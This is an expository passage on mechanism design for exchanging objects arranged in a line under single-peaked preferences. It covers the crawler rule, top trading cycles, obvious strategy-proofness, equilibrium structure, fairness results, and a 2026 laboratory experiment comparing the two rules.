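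Like serial dictatorship, the crawler is efficient because each agent leaves with their favorite of the objects still available. The agents' reports determine the order in which they leave, but the argument works for any order.

Bade shows that the crawler is obviously strategy-proof, and therefore strategy-proof, and derives individual rationality from this. An agent can always keep her endowment by reporting it as her favourite, because the search reaches her before anyone on her right, and agents on her left who leave earlier take only objects to her left. Since the crawler is strategy-proof, reporting her true preferences must give her an object at least as good as her endowment.

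Individual rationality also follows from the steps. An agent moves right only when she prefers the next remaining object on the right to the one she holds, so every move makes her better off. When she leaves, she takes the best object available, which may be the one she holds.

This second argument depends on single-peaked preferences. Suppose the rule accepted the ranking 3, 1, 2 from Ana, while Ben wanted space 1 and Cleo wanted to keep space 3. The search would pass Ana because her favourite is on the right. Ben would take her space, and she would move to space 2, her last choice. Cleo would then keep space 3, leaving Ana worse off than when she started. The crawler can therefore harm a person who wants a space far to the right but prefers her own space to those in between.

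### The crawler as a series of swaps

Any jump to the left is equivalent to a series of swaps between neighbours. Ben gets space 1 by swapping with Ana, and Cleo then gets space 2 by swapping with Ana. In Bade's example, agent 6 reaches house 3 by swapping with agents 5, 4 and 3 in turn. Both people gain from each swap because one wants to move left and the other wants to move right.

Schummer and Serizawa (2019), in *The Role of Characterizations in Market Design*, turned this idea into an alternative procedure called Iterative Swaps. As Huang and Tian describe it, two neighbouring agents swap whenever both agree to. Anyone who holds her favourite remaining object can leave with it, and the agents on either side of her then become neighbours.

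This procedure always has a next step. If nobody holds her favourite, the agent at the left end wants to go right and the agent at the right end wants to go left. So somewhere along the line, an agent who wants to go right is just to the left of one who wants to go left. Each prefers the other's object, so they can swap. The swaps must end, because each one makes two agents better off and nobody worse off.

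A swap between two neighbours who prefer each other's objects never changes the crawler's final allocation, so the allocation does not depend on which pair swaps first. Suppose that Ana holds the object just to the left of Ben's and that each prefers the other's. Anyone farther left who leaves before them takes an object on that side and does not affect either of them. The search then passes Ana and stops at Ben. He takes his favourite remaining object, which is Ana's or one farther left, and Ana moves into the place he vacates. If they had swapped beforehand, the search would have reached Ben one place earlier and he would have taken the same object. Ana would already have been in his old place, and everyone else would have received the same object as without the swap.

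### Starting from the other end

The crawler starts at the left, but Bade noted that a designer could also run it from the right, with every direction reversed. She counted this version as a further rule with the same properties. Tamura and Hosseini proved that the two versions always give the same allocation, although people may leave in a different order, so the choice of starting end favours no one.

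In Tamura and Hosseini's example, each agent i owns object i. Agent 1 ranks the objects 4, 3, 2, 1. Agent 3 ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4. Agents 2 and 4 both rank them 2, 1, 3, 4. The table shows both versions.

| Step | Starting from the left | Starting from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 2 keeps object 2 | Agent 2 keeps object 2 |
| 2 | Agent 3 takes object 1, and agent 1 moves to 3 | Agent 1 takes object 4, agent 4 moves to 3 and agent 3 moves to 1 |
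| 3 | Agent 4 takes object 3, and agent 1 moves to 4 | Agent 3 keeps object 1 |
| 4 | Agent 1 keeps object 4 | Agent 4 keeps object 3 |

Agent 1 leaves last in one version and second in the other, but gets object 4 in both.

Tamura and Hosseini's proof uses the swaps between neighbours. The first person to leave when the search starts from the left swaps with each neighbour in turn until she owns her favourite object. None of these swaps changes the final allocation in either version. She now keeps her favourite in both versions, so we can remove her and the object and repeat the argument with the people who remain.

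Tamura and Hosseini also considered preferences that are single-peaked under more than one order of the objects. Suppose three of six agents rank the objects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other three rank them 2, 1, 5, 3, 6, 4. All these rankings are single-peaked if the objects lie in the order 6, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, and also if objects 1 and 2 swap places. Changing the order changes the sequence in which the search visits the owners. They proved that the allocation stays the same, so a designer who knows the rankings cannot favor an agent by choosing among the orders that fit them.

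Their conclusion that the crawler does not favour agents because of where their endowments lie is true only in the sense that neither end of the line has an advantage. An agent's position still matters, since Ben gets space 1 instead of Cleo only because his endowment is closer to it. The designer could remove this advantage by assigning endowments at random, and the crawler would then give the same lottery over allocations as random priority.

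### Properties that only the crawler has

On a line, the crawler is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, but so are TTC and many other rules. In *Object reallocation problems under single-peaked preferences*, Tamura (2022) found two combinations of properties that only the crawler satisfies.

Both include individual rationality and adjacent-endowment-swapping invariance. The second property means that if two agents own neighbouring objects and each prefers the other's, swapping their endowments before the designer applies the rule does not change which object anyone gets. The earlier argument about Ana and Ben shows that the crawler has this property.

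Under TTC, two neighbours can change the result by swapping before the rule is applied. In the three-neighbour example, Ana and Ben own neighbouring spaces. Without a swap, TTC gives space 1 to Cleo and leaves Ben with space 2. If Ana and Ben swap first, Ben owns space 1 and keeps it, while Ana trades space 2 for Cleo's space 3. Ben gains from the swap and Ana loses nothing. Under the crawler, people farther apart, like Ana and Dan, can change the result with an early trade.

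The first combination adds separability, which requires that if an agent ends up with her own endowment, removing her and that object from the problem does not change what anyone else gets. The crawler is the only rule that satisfies individual rationality, swapping invariance and separability.

To see why, take any rule with these properties and the first agent who would leave under the crawler. If she does not own her favourite, everyone between her and that object wants to move right. She can therefore swap with each of them in turn until she owns it, and by swapping invariance none of these swaps changes the allocation. By individual rationality, the rule must then give her the object. By separability, we can remove her and the object and repeat the argument on the smaller problem.

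The second combination replaces separability with strategy-proofness and non-bossiness (nobody can change another agent's object without changing her own). Suppose an agent is certain to keep her endowment. If another agent moves that object up or down his ranking, strategy-proofness ensures that his own object stays the same, and non-bossiness then ensures that everyone else's does too. The others' rankings of the object therefore don't affect the allocation, so we can ignore the object and its owner, as separability allowed in the first proof.

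Both combinations imply efficiency, though neither includes it, because the only rule that satisfies them is efficient. The first also implies strategy-proofness, which it does not include. Individual rationality and swapping invariance are both essential. Serial dictatorship, which ignores endowments, has every property in the two combinations except individual rationality. The rule that everyone keeps her endowment has all of them except swapping invariance.

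Tamura's theorems are more useful for understanding the crawler than for recommending it. Swapping invariance is attractive if neighbours can trade quietly before the exchange, but it is less clear why a designer should worry only about trades between neighbours. Someone who cares more about pair rationality would reject the crawler.

### When people do not report honestly

Under a strategy-proof rule, no agent can gain by lying, but agents may still lie. A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can get a better object by changing her own report while the others keep theirs. Honest reports form an equilibrium under any strategy-proof rule, but so do some dishonest ones. If Ana believes that nobody will give her a better space, she loses nothing by claiming that she already has her favourite.

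Kurashita studied every allocation that the crawler can produce in equilibrium. In one of his examples, agents 1 to 4 own objects 1 to 4, with these true rankings:

| Agent | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 want to swap, and so do agents 3 and 4. Honest reports lead to both swaps. But if agents 1 and 2 each claim to like their own object best, neither can bring about their swap by becoming honest alone. The same is true of agents 3 and 4. This gives four equilibrium allocations: both pairs swap, only the first pair swaps, only the second pair swaps, or nobody swaps. For every agent, the first allocation is at least as good as the others, and the last is no better than the others. The middle two can't be ranked this way because each is better for a different pair.

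Kurashita proved that the crawler's equilibrium allocations always form a complete lattice. If each agent receives whichever she prefers of her objects in any two equilibrium allocations, the result is also an equilibrium allocation. The same is true if each agent receives the object she likes less. The endowments are at the bottom of the lattice and the honest allocation is at the top, so every agent likes the honest allocation at least as much as any other equilibrium allocation.

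It is surprising that giving everyone the better of two objects works, because two agents might pick the same one. Kurashita's proof first shows that any allocation that comes from an equilibrium also comes from one in which each agent reports that her favourite object is the one she receives. To test an allocation, we therefore only need to check which objects each agent could get if all the others reported this way. The agents who could get a given object form an unbroken stretch of the line that includes its recipient and its original owner.

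Kurashita uses these stretches to compare two equilibrium allocations, x and y. If an object goes to one agent in x and to another in y, at least one of them could have seized it in the allocation where the other has it. Suppose agent i prefers her object in y to her object in x, and agent j has her y object in x. Agent i could not have seized it in x, or x would not be an equilibrium. So agent j could have seized it in y, and because y is an equilibrium, he must also prefer what he gets in y. The same argument applies to whoever has agent j's y object in x, and so on until it returns to agent i. The agents whose objects differ therefore form groups that exchange objects among themselves, and everyone in a group prefers the same allocation. As a result, giving each agent whichever of her two objects she prefers never assigns an object twice.

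TTC does not always have this structure. Kurashita's example has three agents, whom we can again call Ana, Ben and Cleo. They own spaces 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Ana and Ben both rank the spaces 3, 2, 1, and Cleo ranks them 2, 1, 3. TTC has three equilibrium allocations in this example.

| Equilibrium allocation under TTC | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps her or his endowment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
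| Honest reports | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ana and Cleo swap | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last allocation arises if Ben claims that space 2 is his favourite and Cleo claims that space 1 is hers. Ana and Cleo then point to each other, so Ben cannot get space 3 whatever he reports. Cleo cannot get space 2 because Ben is pointing to himself. Neither can gain by reporting honestly alone, but both would be better off if they both did. Their false reports give Ana her first choice instead of her last. Giving everyone the better object from the last two allocations would assign space 3 to both Ana and Ben, and no equilibrium allocation is at least as good for everyone as each of these two.

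The crawler gives the same allocation as TTC when these three are honest. But under the crawler, the swap between Ana and Cleo is not an equilibrium, because Ben can undo it by himself by reporting honestly. If he does so while Cleo claims to want space 1, Cleo takes space 1, Ana moves to space 2, and Ben moves to space 3, his favourite.

Under TTC, Ana may benefit if the others settle on a pattern of misreporting, so she has a reason to encourage it by telling Ben that he has no chance of getting space 3. Under the crawler, nobody does better in a dishonest equilibrium than if everyone had been honest, and nobody ends up with a space she likes less than the one she started with.

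This guarantee covers only equilibria, so a mistaken report can still help someone else. In the original three-neighbour example, suppose Ben wrongly reports that space 2 is his favourite. He keeps it, and Cleo gets space 1, which she prefers to what she gets when everyone reports honestly. Ben could do better by correcting his report, so this is not an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't limit the harm that dishonest equilibria can do. If everyone claims to like her own object best, no agent can gain by changing her report alone, and no useful trades happen.

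Bochet and Tumennasan found a similar structure in 2020 for rules that divide a fixed amount of a divisible good among people with single-peaked preferences. Many of those rules are, like the crawler, obviously strategy-proof, so the two properties might be linked. But obvious strategy-proofness alone does not produce a lattice. TTC with three agents on a line also has an obviously strategy-proof version, and Kurashita's example shows that its equilibrium allocations need not form a lattice. He leaves the exact relation between the two properties open.

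## Obviously strategy-proof rules for ordered objects

Agents can't gain by misreporting their preferences under a strategy-proof rule, but they may not realise this. To check it for TTC, Ana would have to work out which cycles could form after every combination of reports. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter condition satisfied by procedures in which nobody needs such reasoning. When objects lie on a line, the crawler satisfies this condition for any number of agents, while TTC satisfies it only for three or fewer.

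### The worst of honesty against the best of lying

Li's condition applies to games, which are procedures that unfold one decision at a time. Honest play is obviously dominant for an agent if, at each of her decisions, the worst outcome she could get by staying honest from then on is at least as good as the best outcome she could get by doing something else now.

Ordinary strategy-proofness compares an honest report with a lie while holding the other agents' behaviour fixed. Obvious strategy-proofness is stricter. It compares the worst outcome the others' choices could produce after an honest choice with the best they could produce after a dishonest one. If the honest choice is still at least as good, an agent does not need to predict what anyone else will do. Bade reports Li's argument that even people who have limited reasoning ability, or who suspect the organiser of fraud, never see a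 reason to deviate.

Li's main example is an auction. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana would pay up to £100 for a painting. No other bid ever does better for her than bidding £100, but this isn't obvious in Li's sense, because she may lose and gain nothing if she bids £100, while she may win the painting for £10 if she bids £120.

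In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Ana's honest plan is to stay in until the price reaches £100. At £60, she has no reason to leave, because staying carries no risk while she can still leave later. At £100, she loses nothing by leaving, since she could only win at that price or a higher one. The two auctions have the same winner and price when everyone is honest, but honesty is obviously dominant only in the clock auction.

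Obvious strategy-proofness implies strategy-proofness. Suppose Ana plays as if she had a different ranking. At the first decision where this changes what she does, obvious strategy-proofness ensures that the worst outcome she could get by playing honestly from then on is at least as good for her as the best she could get by lying. She therefore cannot gain by lying, whatever the others do.

Strictly speaking, obvious strategy-proofness is a property of the procedure used to carry out a rule, as Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) point out in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler*. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if at least one game produces its allocations and makes honesty obviously dominant. In a serial dictatorship, for example, suppose Ana is second in the order and likes space 1 best, then 2, then 3. If everyone hands in a list, an honest list may get her space 2, because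 the first person may take space 1. A list with space 2 at the top may get her space 1, if the first person takes space 2. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant. But if the organiser calls people up one at a time, Ana sees which spaces are left and takes the one she likes best.

### The impossibility when every ranking is allowed

Li proved that no game makes TTC obviously strategy-proof when there are at least three agents and each can have any ranking. To see why, suppose that each of the three neighbours ranks her own space last but may rank either of the other two first. Ana's ranking is then 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1. A game that works for all rankings must also work for these, and some neighbour must be the first to reveal which of her two possible rankings she has.

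Suppose Ana goes first and her true ranking is 2, 3, 1. If she is honest, she may keep space 1, because Ben and Cleo may want to swap with each other. If she claims to want space 3 most, she may get it, because Cleo may want space 1. Ana prefers space 3 to space 1, so honesty is not obviously dominant for her. The same argument applies if Ben or Cleo goes first. The organiser therefore cannot get any information from the first agent while keeping honesty obviously dominant, and cannot find the TTC allocation without some information. Adding agents who like their own objects best doesn't change this.

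When all rankings are allowed, TTC is the only rule that is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, by Ma's theorem. TTC is not obviously strategy-proof with three or more agents, so no efficient and individually rational rule is obviously strategy-proof in that case.

Single-peaked preferences remove both parts of this obstacle. Ma's theorem no longer holds, so a designer can consider rules other than TTC. The argument against TTC with three agents also fails, because it relies on Ben having the rankings 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2, which are not single-peaked because they put the middle space last.

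### Taking or passing

Bade turned the crawler into a game in which each agent in turn, starting from the left, can take any remaining object up to and including the one she holds, or pass. Ana, who holds the leftmost space, can take it or pass. If she passes, Ben can take space 1, take space 2 or pass. The agent at the right-hand end cannot pass. When someone takes an object and leaves, the agents she has moved past shift right as usual, and the remaining agents choose again, starting from the left.

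An honest agent passes if she prefers the next remaining object on her right to the one she holds, and otherwise takes her favourite remaining object. When all agents play honestly, their passes reproduce the crawler's search, so everyone gets the same object as under the crawler.

Bade proved that honest play is obviously dominant. There are two cases:

- **Honesty tells her to take an object.** Because her preferences are single-peaked, her favourite remaining object is the one she holds or one to its left. She can therefore take it now, and nothing she could get by deviating is better.
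- **Honesty tells her to pass.** Her favourite remaining object is to the right of the one she holds. If she deviates, she must take the object she holds or one to its left, and single-peakedness makes the one she holds the best of these. If she passes and stays honest, she moves only to objects she likes better than the one before, and she finally takes the best object left. She therefore does at least as well as with the object she holds now.

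Since obvious strategy-proofness implies strategy-proofness, this also proves that the crawler is strategy-proof.

The second case shows why the game needs single-peaked preferences. If Ana ranked the spaces 3, 1, 2, she could pass and end up with space 2, her last choice, as in the previous section, even though she could have taken space 1 at the start.

Agents in Bade's game answer questions one at a time, so an agent who is asked can learn something about the choices of particular neighbours. Chernulich and colleagues designed an obviously strategy-proof version of the crawler that reveals less. Agents choose at the same time within each stage. Each sees only the object she holds and the nearest available one in the direction she wants to move, and decides whether to stop or continue. The decision resembles choosing whether to stay in a clock auction, except that each agent moves at her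 own pace and advances only when the neighbouring holder agrees to trade.

Passing is safe only for someone who keeps playing sensibly. Suppose Ben ranks the spaces 3, 2, 1 and passes, after which Cleo keeps space 3 and Ana passes. If Ben then carelessly takes space 1, he does worse than if he had taken space 2 at the start. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* introduces a stricter condition, strong obvious strategy-proofness, which also allows for an agent's own later mistakes when judging the worst outcome of a choice. Efficient rules that meet this condition are almost sequential dictatorships, in which people choose one after another. The crawler is therefore harder to play well than simply picking from a menu, though usually much easier than TTC.

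### Why top trading cycles stops at three

With three neighbours on a line, TTC can also be run as an obviously strategy-proof game. Bade's game starts by asking Ben for his favourite space. If it is space 2, he keeps it, and Ana and Cleo each say whether they want to swap with each other.

If Ben's favourite is space 1, Ana answers next. If she likes her own space best, everyone keeps their endowment. If she wants space 2, she and Ben swap. If she wants space 3, Cleo can have any space she likes, and TTC determines what the other two get.

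Ben can safely answer first because his ranking must be 1, 2, 3 if he wants space 1. He gets space 1 or 2 if he answers honestly, and space 2 or 3 if he lies. When Ana wants space 3, she gets space 3 or 2 if she answers honestly, and space 2 or 1 if she lies. If Ben's favourite is space 3, the game is the mirror image, with Cleo answering before Ana.

This is impossible with a fourth neighbour, Dan, who owns space 4. Suppose Ben ranks the spaces 4, 3, 2, 1, and the organiser asks whether he most wants space 3 or 4. The table compares a bad outcome after an honest answer with a good outcome after a lie.

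| Ben says he wants | Ana wants | Cleo wants | Dan wants | Result under TTC | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, honestly | 4 | 1 | 3 | Ana, Dan and Cleo trade in a cycle | 2 |
| 3, dishonestly | 2 | 1 | 3 | Ana, Ben and Cleo trade in a cycle | 3 |

Ben prefers space 3 to space 2, so honesty is not obviously dominant. He does not gain by lying in either case once the other reports are fixed, so TTC is still strategy-proof.

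No game can make TTC obviously strategy-proof for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, whatever questions it asks. Suppose Ana and Ben want to move right, while Cleo and Dan want to move left. Bade showed that none of them can safely reveal anything beyond that direction, because any further question leads to a comparison like Ben's. But these directions alone do not determine the TTC allocation. In the table, each agent wants to move in the same direction in both rows, yet the allocations differ. The result still holds if we add agents who like their own objects best.

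### Why median voting is different

Median voting is strategy-proof under single-peaked preferences, but not obviously strategy-proof. Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski proved this in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) and found that very few efficient rules are obviously strategy-proof in the settings they studied.

The difficulty arises even with three voters. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo choose a meeting time by taking the median of their favourite times. Someone must be the first to reveal anything about their favourite. If Ana goes first, Ben and Cleo can still secure any time by both naming it, because the median of three votes is always the time that two of them share. Ana may therefore get her least preferred time after answering honestly and her favourite after lying.

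The crawler avoids this because each person receives a separate object. Once someone takes a space, nobody can change her outcome. Separate outcomes also help when people divide a fixed amount of something and each has an ideal share. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2021), in *All Sequential Allotment Rules Are Obviously Strategy-proof*, proved that every rule in a family of strategy-proof rules for that problem passes Li's test when preferences are single-peaked.

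But giving people separate objects is not enough, since TTC does that too. The game must also let people secure something good before others can take it, and let them wait without risking what they already have.

### Rules that jump

The crawler is efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof on the single-peaked domain. With three agents, so is TTC. Bade conjectured that every obviously strategy-proof rule on this domain is a combination of the crawler, its right-to-left version and TTC for three agents. Tamura and Hosseini showed that the two versions of the crawler are the same rule, so one of them can be dropped from the list.

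Tamura later showed in *Obviously Strategy-proof Rules for Object Reallocation* that a rule on the single-peaked domain is efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof if and only if it is what he calls a crawler-jumper rule.

*On the Merit Principle in Strategic Exchange* (Liu and Zeng, 2025) introduces the Designator, an example of a rule with jumps. It has all three properties, so by Tamura's theorem it is a crawler-jumper rule. The Designator first lets anyone who likes her own object best among those remaining leave with it, and repeats this until no one who remains does. Like the crawler, it then searches from the left for someone who does not want to move right. She takes her favourite remaining object, but the object she gives up may go to someone beyond her immediate neighbour.

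The agent who jumps is the original owner of the object that the leaving agent liked best after the first stage. She inherits the leaving agent's place if she is still present and holds an object between the object just taken and that place. Agents to her left whose places the move disturbs each shift one object to the right, as under the crawler, while the agents she jumps over keep their objects.

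Suppose Ana and Ben rank four spaces 4, 3, 2, 1, while Cleo and Dan rank them 1, 2, 3, 4. Cleo takes space 1, which Ana owned. Under the crawler, Ana would then move to space 2 and Ben to space 3. Under the Designator, Ana jumps over Ben to space 3 because Cleo wanted her space. Dan then takes space 2. He also liked Ana's original space best, so Ana inherits space 4, and Ben moves from space 2 to space 3. The table compares the final allocation with those of the other two rules.

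| Agent | TTC | Crawler | Designator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A jump can move someone past the object she wants. Suppose that, from best to worst, Ana ranks three spaces 2, 1, 3, Ben ranks them 3, 2, 1 and Cleo ranks them 1, 2, 3. Cleo takes space 1, and Ana jumps to space 3, her last choice. Ben, who holds space 2, still wants to move right, so the search reaches Ana next. She takes space 2, her favourite, and Ben gets space 3.

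Liu and Zeng proved that nobody finishes with an object she likes less than one she held earlier, so passing is safe even though a move may temporarily make an agent worse off. In their game, a person who takes an object can also name who inherits her place. She has no reason to lie about this, because she already has the best object available to her.

### Fairness to the owners of popular objects

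Liu and Zeng designed the Designator to reward agents whose objects are in demand, following the merit principle that rewards should reflect contributions. In an exchange without money, they measure an agent's contribution by how much others want her object.

Liu and Zeng first set aside everyone who owns her favourite object, together with that object. They repeat this with the remaining objects until nobody left owns her favourite. They then consider cases in which everyone left has one of the same two objects as her favourite. The owners of these two objects must want each other's, because neither wants her own. Liu and Zeng compare three requirements for such cases.

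| Requirement | Obviously strategy-proof rules on a line |
|---|---|
| Both owners get their favourites | None satisfies this with four or more agents, if it is also efficient and individually rational |
| At least one owner gets her favourite, and an owner whose object everyone else wants must get hers | The Designator satisfies this, but the crawler does not |
| An owner whose object everyone else wants must get her favourite | Every efficient and individually rational one satisfies this |

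In the example with four neighbours, Ana owns the space that Cleo and Dan want, and Dan owns the space that Ana and Ben want. TTC lets Ana and Dan swap, so both get their first choice. The crawler gives neither of them their first choice, and the Designator gives only Ana hers.

To see why both owners cannot always get their favourites, suppose Ben is the first to reveal anything and his true ranking is 3, 4, 2, 1. If he is honest, Ana may rank the spaces 3, 2, 1, 4, while Cleo and Dan both rank them 1, 2, 3, 4. Ana and Cleo own the two popular spaces, so Ana gets space 3 and Cleo gets space 1 under the first requirement, and efficiency then requires that Ben get space 4. But if Ben falsely ranks the spaces 4, 3, 2, 1, the others may have the rankings in the earlier example, in which case Ana and Dan would have to swap and efficiency would require that Ben get space 3, his true favourite.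 Liu and Zeng found a similar comparison for each of the four agents, so no agent can safely be the first to reveal anything.

This result also implies that, with four or more agents on a line, no efficient and individually rational rule can be both obviously strategy-proof and pair rational. A pair-rational rule must give the owners of the two popular objects each other's object, since they could otherwise do better by swapping endowments. The crawler leaves some such trades unmade, and so must any other rule that is efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof.

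Liu and Zeng's other main result applies to domains that meet two conditions. Any two objects must be linked by a chain in which any two consecutive objects can be an agent's top two, in either order, and the domain must contain two rankings that are exact opposites. On such a domain, an efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof rule can meet even the weakest of the three requirements if and only if all the rankings are single-peaked for some common order of the objects.

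The fairness requirement is essential to this theorem. Liu and Zeng add the ranking 1, 3, 2 to the four single-peaked rankings of three spaces and show that the crawler remains efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof. But suppose Ana ranks the spaces 3, 2, 1, Ben ranks them 1, 2, 3 and Cleo has the new ranking. Ben takes space 1, so Cleo keeps space 3, her second choice. Ana gets space 2, which is only her second choice, although both of the others most wanted her space.

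The richness condition also matters because it excludes the single-dipped domain, where only the two end objects can be anyone's favourite. Liu and Zeng note that Tamura proved in 2023 that TTC is obviously strategy-proof on this domain. The organiser can ask the owners of the two end objects whether they want to keep them or swap, then repeat the question as objects leave. An owner who agrees to swap risks nothing, because she keeps her object if the other owner refuses.

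How much the fairness results matter depends on whether owning a popular object deserves a reward. The case for a reward is stronger if Ana gave up something to get her parking space than if the organiser assigned it to her by chance. In the four-neighbour example, all three rules give two people their first choices and two their second, so they differ only in who gets a first choice. The Designator is also biased towards one side. When there are two popular objects, it always gives the owner of the left one her favourite, and a mirror-image version would favour the other owner.

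## A laboratory test of the crawler against top trading cycles

Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness to explain why people play honestly more often under some strategy-proof procedures than under others. In August 2026 Chernulich and colleagues reported an experiment on TTC and the crawler with 200 students at the University of Osaka. Each rule came in two forms. In the static form, subjects submitted a ranking and a computer applied the rule. In the gradual form, they made choices at each stage of the procedure. All four versions are strategy-proof, but with five agents only the gradual crawler is obviously strategy-proof.

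### Four ways to run an exchange

Each version had 50 subjects, and each subject played only one version. They played 20 rounds in groups of five, and the computer formed new groups at random every round. Each member of a group owned one of five objects arranged in a line. The experimenters assigned everyone a single-peaked ranking and paid 2,250 yen for a subject's first choice and 500 yen less for each place further down, to 250 yen for her last. They paid for one randomly drawn round, plus 750 yen for taking part. Subjects saw only their own ranking and endowment, and after each round they learned only which object they had received.

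Chernulich and colleagues built 20 environments, each with its own set of rankings, and used the same 20 in every version. In each of them, TTC and the crawler give the same allocation if everyone is honest, and nobody keeps her endowment. Any difference in results must therefore come from how people play. One environment looks like this, with names added:

| Subject | Owns | True ranking | Gets if everyone is honest |
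|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Dan | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Eve | 5 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 1 | 4 |

In both static versions, each subject submits one of the 16 single-peaked rankings, and that is her only decision.

In the gradual TTC, everyone starts by choosing any of the five objects. If the choices form a cycle, the people in it get the objects they chose and leave. The others keep their choices as long as those objects remain. Anyone whose chosen object is gone must choose the nearest remaining object on one side of it or the other. If everyone in the example is honest, Ana and Ben choose each other's objects and leave. Dan also chose object 1, so he must now choose object 3, the nearest one left. Cleo has chosen Eve's object and Eve has chosen Dan's, so the three of them trade.

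In the gradual crawler, each subject first chooses her own object or one next to it. Anyone who chooses her own object leaves with it, and two neighbours who choose each other's objects exchange them. After that, a subject can move only in the direction she first chose, and at each new decision she either stops with the object she holds or tries for the next remaining one. In the example, Ana exchanges with Ben, and Cleo with Dan. Ben has reached the end of the line, so he leaves with object 1. Ana then stops at object 2, while Cleo continues and exchanges with Eve. Dan tries for object 2, but Ana has kept it and nothing else remains on that side, so he keeps object 3. Eve gets object 4.

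Honesty is safe at every step of the gradual crawler for the same reason as in Bade's version, but it is not always safe in the gradual TTC. Suppose Ana owns object 1 and likes object 3 best, then 2, then 1. If she honestly chooses 3, Ben and Cleo may trade with each other while Dan and Eve keep their own objects, leaving Ana with object 1. If she chooses 2 instead, Ben may choose 3 and Cleo may choose 1, and the resulting cycle gives her object 2. The static versions fail Li's test in a similar way, even though the static crawler applies the same rule as the gradual one. With the same preferences, Ana may keep object 1 if she submits her true ranking, but she may get object 2 if she submits a ranking with 2 at the top.

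### What happened

Chernulich and colleagues preregistered their main prediction, which was that the gradual crawler would be more efficient than each of the other versions. They scored each object by its place in the recipient's true ranking, then measured efficiency as the group's total score divided by the total it would have had if everyone had been honest.

| Version | Efficiency | Honest first choice | Honest throughout | Worse than endowment |
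|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual crawler | 93.3% | 94.2% | 62.6% | 0.3% |
| Static TTC | 86.3% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 0.7% |
| Static crawler | 81.0% | 55.1% | 49.4% | 0.3% |
| Gradual TTC | 80.5% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 0.1% |

The efficiency figures make the losses look smaller than they are, because a group scores well above zero even if nobody trades. In the example, the group earns 10,250 yen if everyone plays honestly and 6,750 yen, about two-thirds as much, if everyone keeps their endowment. In a group like this, an efficiency of 80% means the subjects missed more than half of the possible gains from trade.

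The four versions did about equally well in the first three rounds. From the fourth round on, the gradual crawler was ahead in every round and reached 100% efficiency in several. Its average efficiency rose from 90.6% in the first ten rounds to 99.4% in the last ten, while none of the others improved significantly. (For every version, these half-session figures are one or two points higher than the overall ones.) Subjects seem to have needed a little practice to learn to play the gradual crawler almost perfectly.

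The benefit came from combining the crawler rule with letting people choose in stages. The rule alone can't account for it, because the static crawler did much worse than the gradual one, and the gradual TTC did no better than the static TTC, so choosing in stages isn't enough either. An organiser who adopts the crawler but asks everyone to hand in a list would therefore probably lose most of the benefit.

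The static TTC, however, had the highest rate of honesty throughout the procedure, although its lead over the gradual crawler was not significant in the main tests. Many subjects in the gradual crawler started in the right direction and made a mistake later, but these mistakes seem to have done the group little harm. Very few subjects in any version ended up with something worse than their endowment, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one version over another for protecting owners.

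### How strong the evidence is

The main tests treat each group in each round as an independent observation, which gives 200 observations per version. By these tests, the gradual crawler is clearly more efficient than each of the other versions. But the same 50 people, in only two sessions of 25, produced all 200 observations. People in the same session met repeatedly and could pick up habits from one another.

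Chernulich and colleagues therefore also ran a regression that allows for similarities within sessions. The gradual crawler's lead over the gradual TTC, 12.8 percentage points, remains significant at the 1% level. Its lead over the static crawler is almost as large, at 12.3 points, but significant only at the 10% level. Its lead of 7.1 points over the static TTC is no longer significant. That comparison matters most in practice, because an organiser who doesn't use the gradual crawler would probably run TTC from submitted rankings. Even these significance levels may be too favourable, since corrections for similarities within sessions are unreliable with only eight sessions. In the same regression, the gap between the two versions of TTC is about one standard error, so the experiment doesn't establish that choosing in stages made TTC worse.

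The rates of honest first choices are hard to compare because the tasks differ. Cleo's ranking in the example is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. In the gradual TTC, her first choice counts as honest only if she picks object 5. In the gradual crawler, she only has to move right, so picking object 4 also counts as honest. Someone choosing at random would be right 40% of the time on average in the gradual crawler and 20% of the time in the gradual TTC, so guessing can't explain a rate of 94.2%. However, because nobody's favourite was her own object, subjects at either end of the line were always right to move, and they may have noticed this after a few rounds.

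The comparison of honesty throughout has the opposite bias, because subjects in a gradual mechanism may have several chances to be dishonest, while those in a static mechanism have only one. The figures are also uncertain. The regression for this measure implies a rate of 58.7% for the gradual crawler and 37.4% for the gradual TTC, well below the 52.3% in the main results. Chernulich and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the static TTC has the highest rate in both sets of figures.

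An honest ranking does not prove that a subject understood the incentives, either. Most people would list objects in the order they like them even if they had no idea how the rule worked. To separate understanding from this default, Guillen and Veszteg (2025), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, designed reversed versions of TTC and of deferred acceptance, a rule common in school admissions. Efficiency is a better measure for comparing the four versions because it depends on what people received, not on how the experimenters classified their choices.

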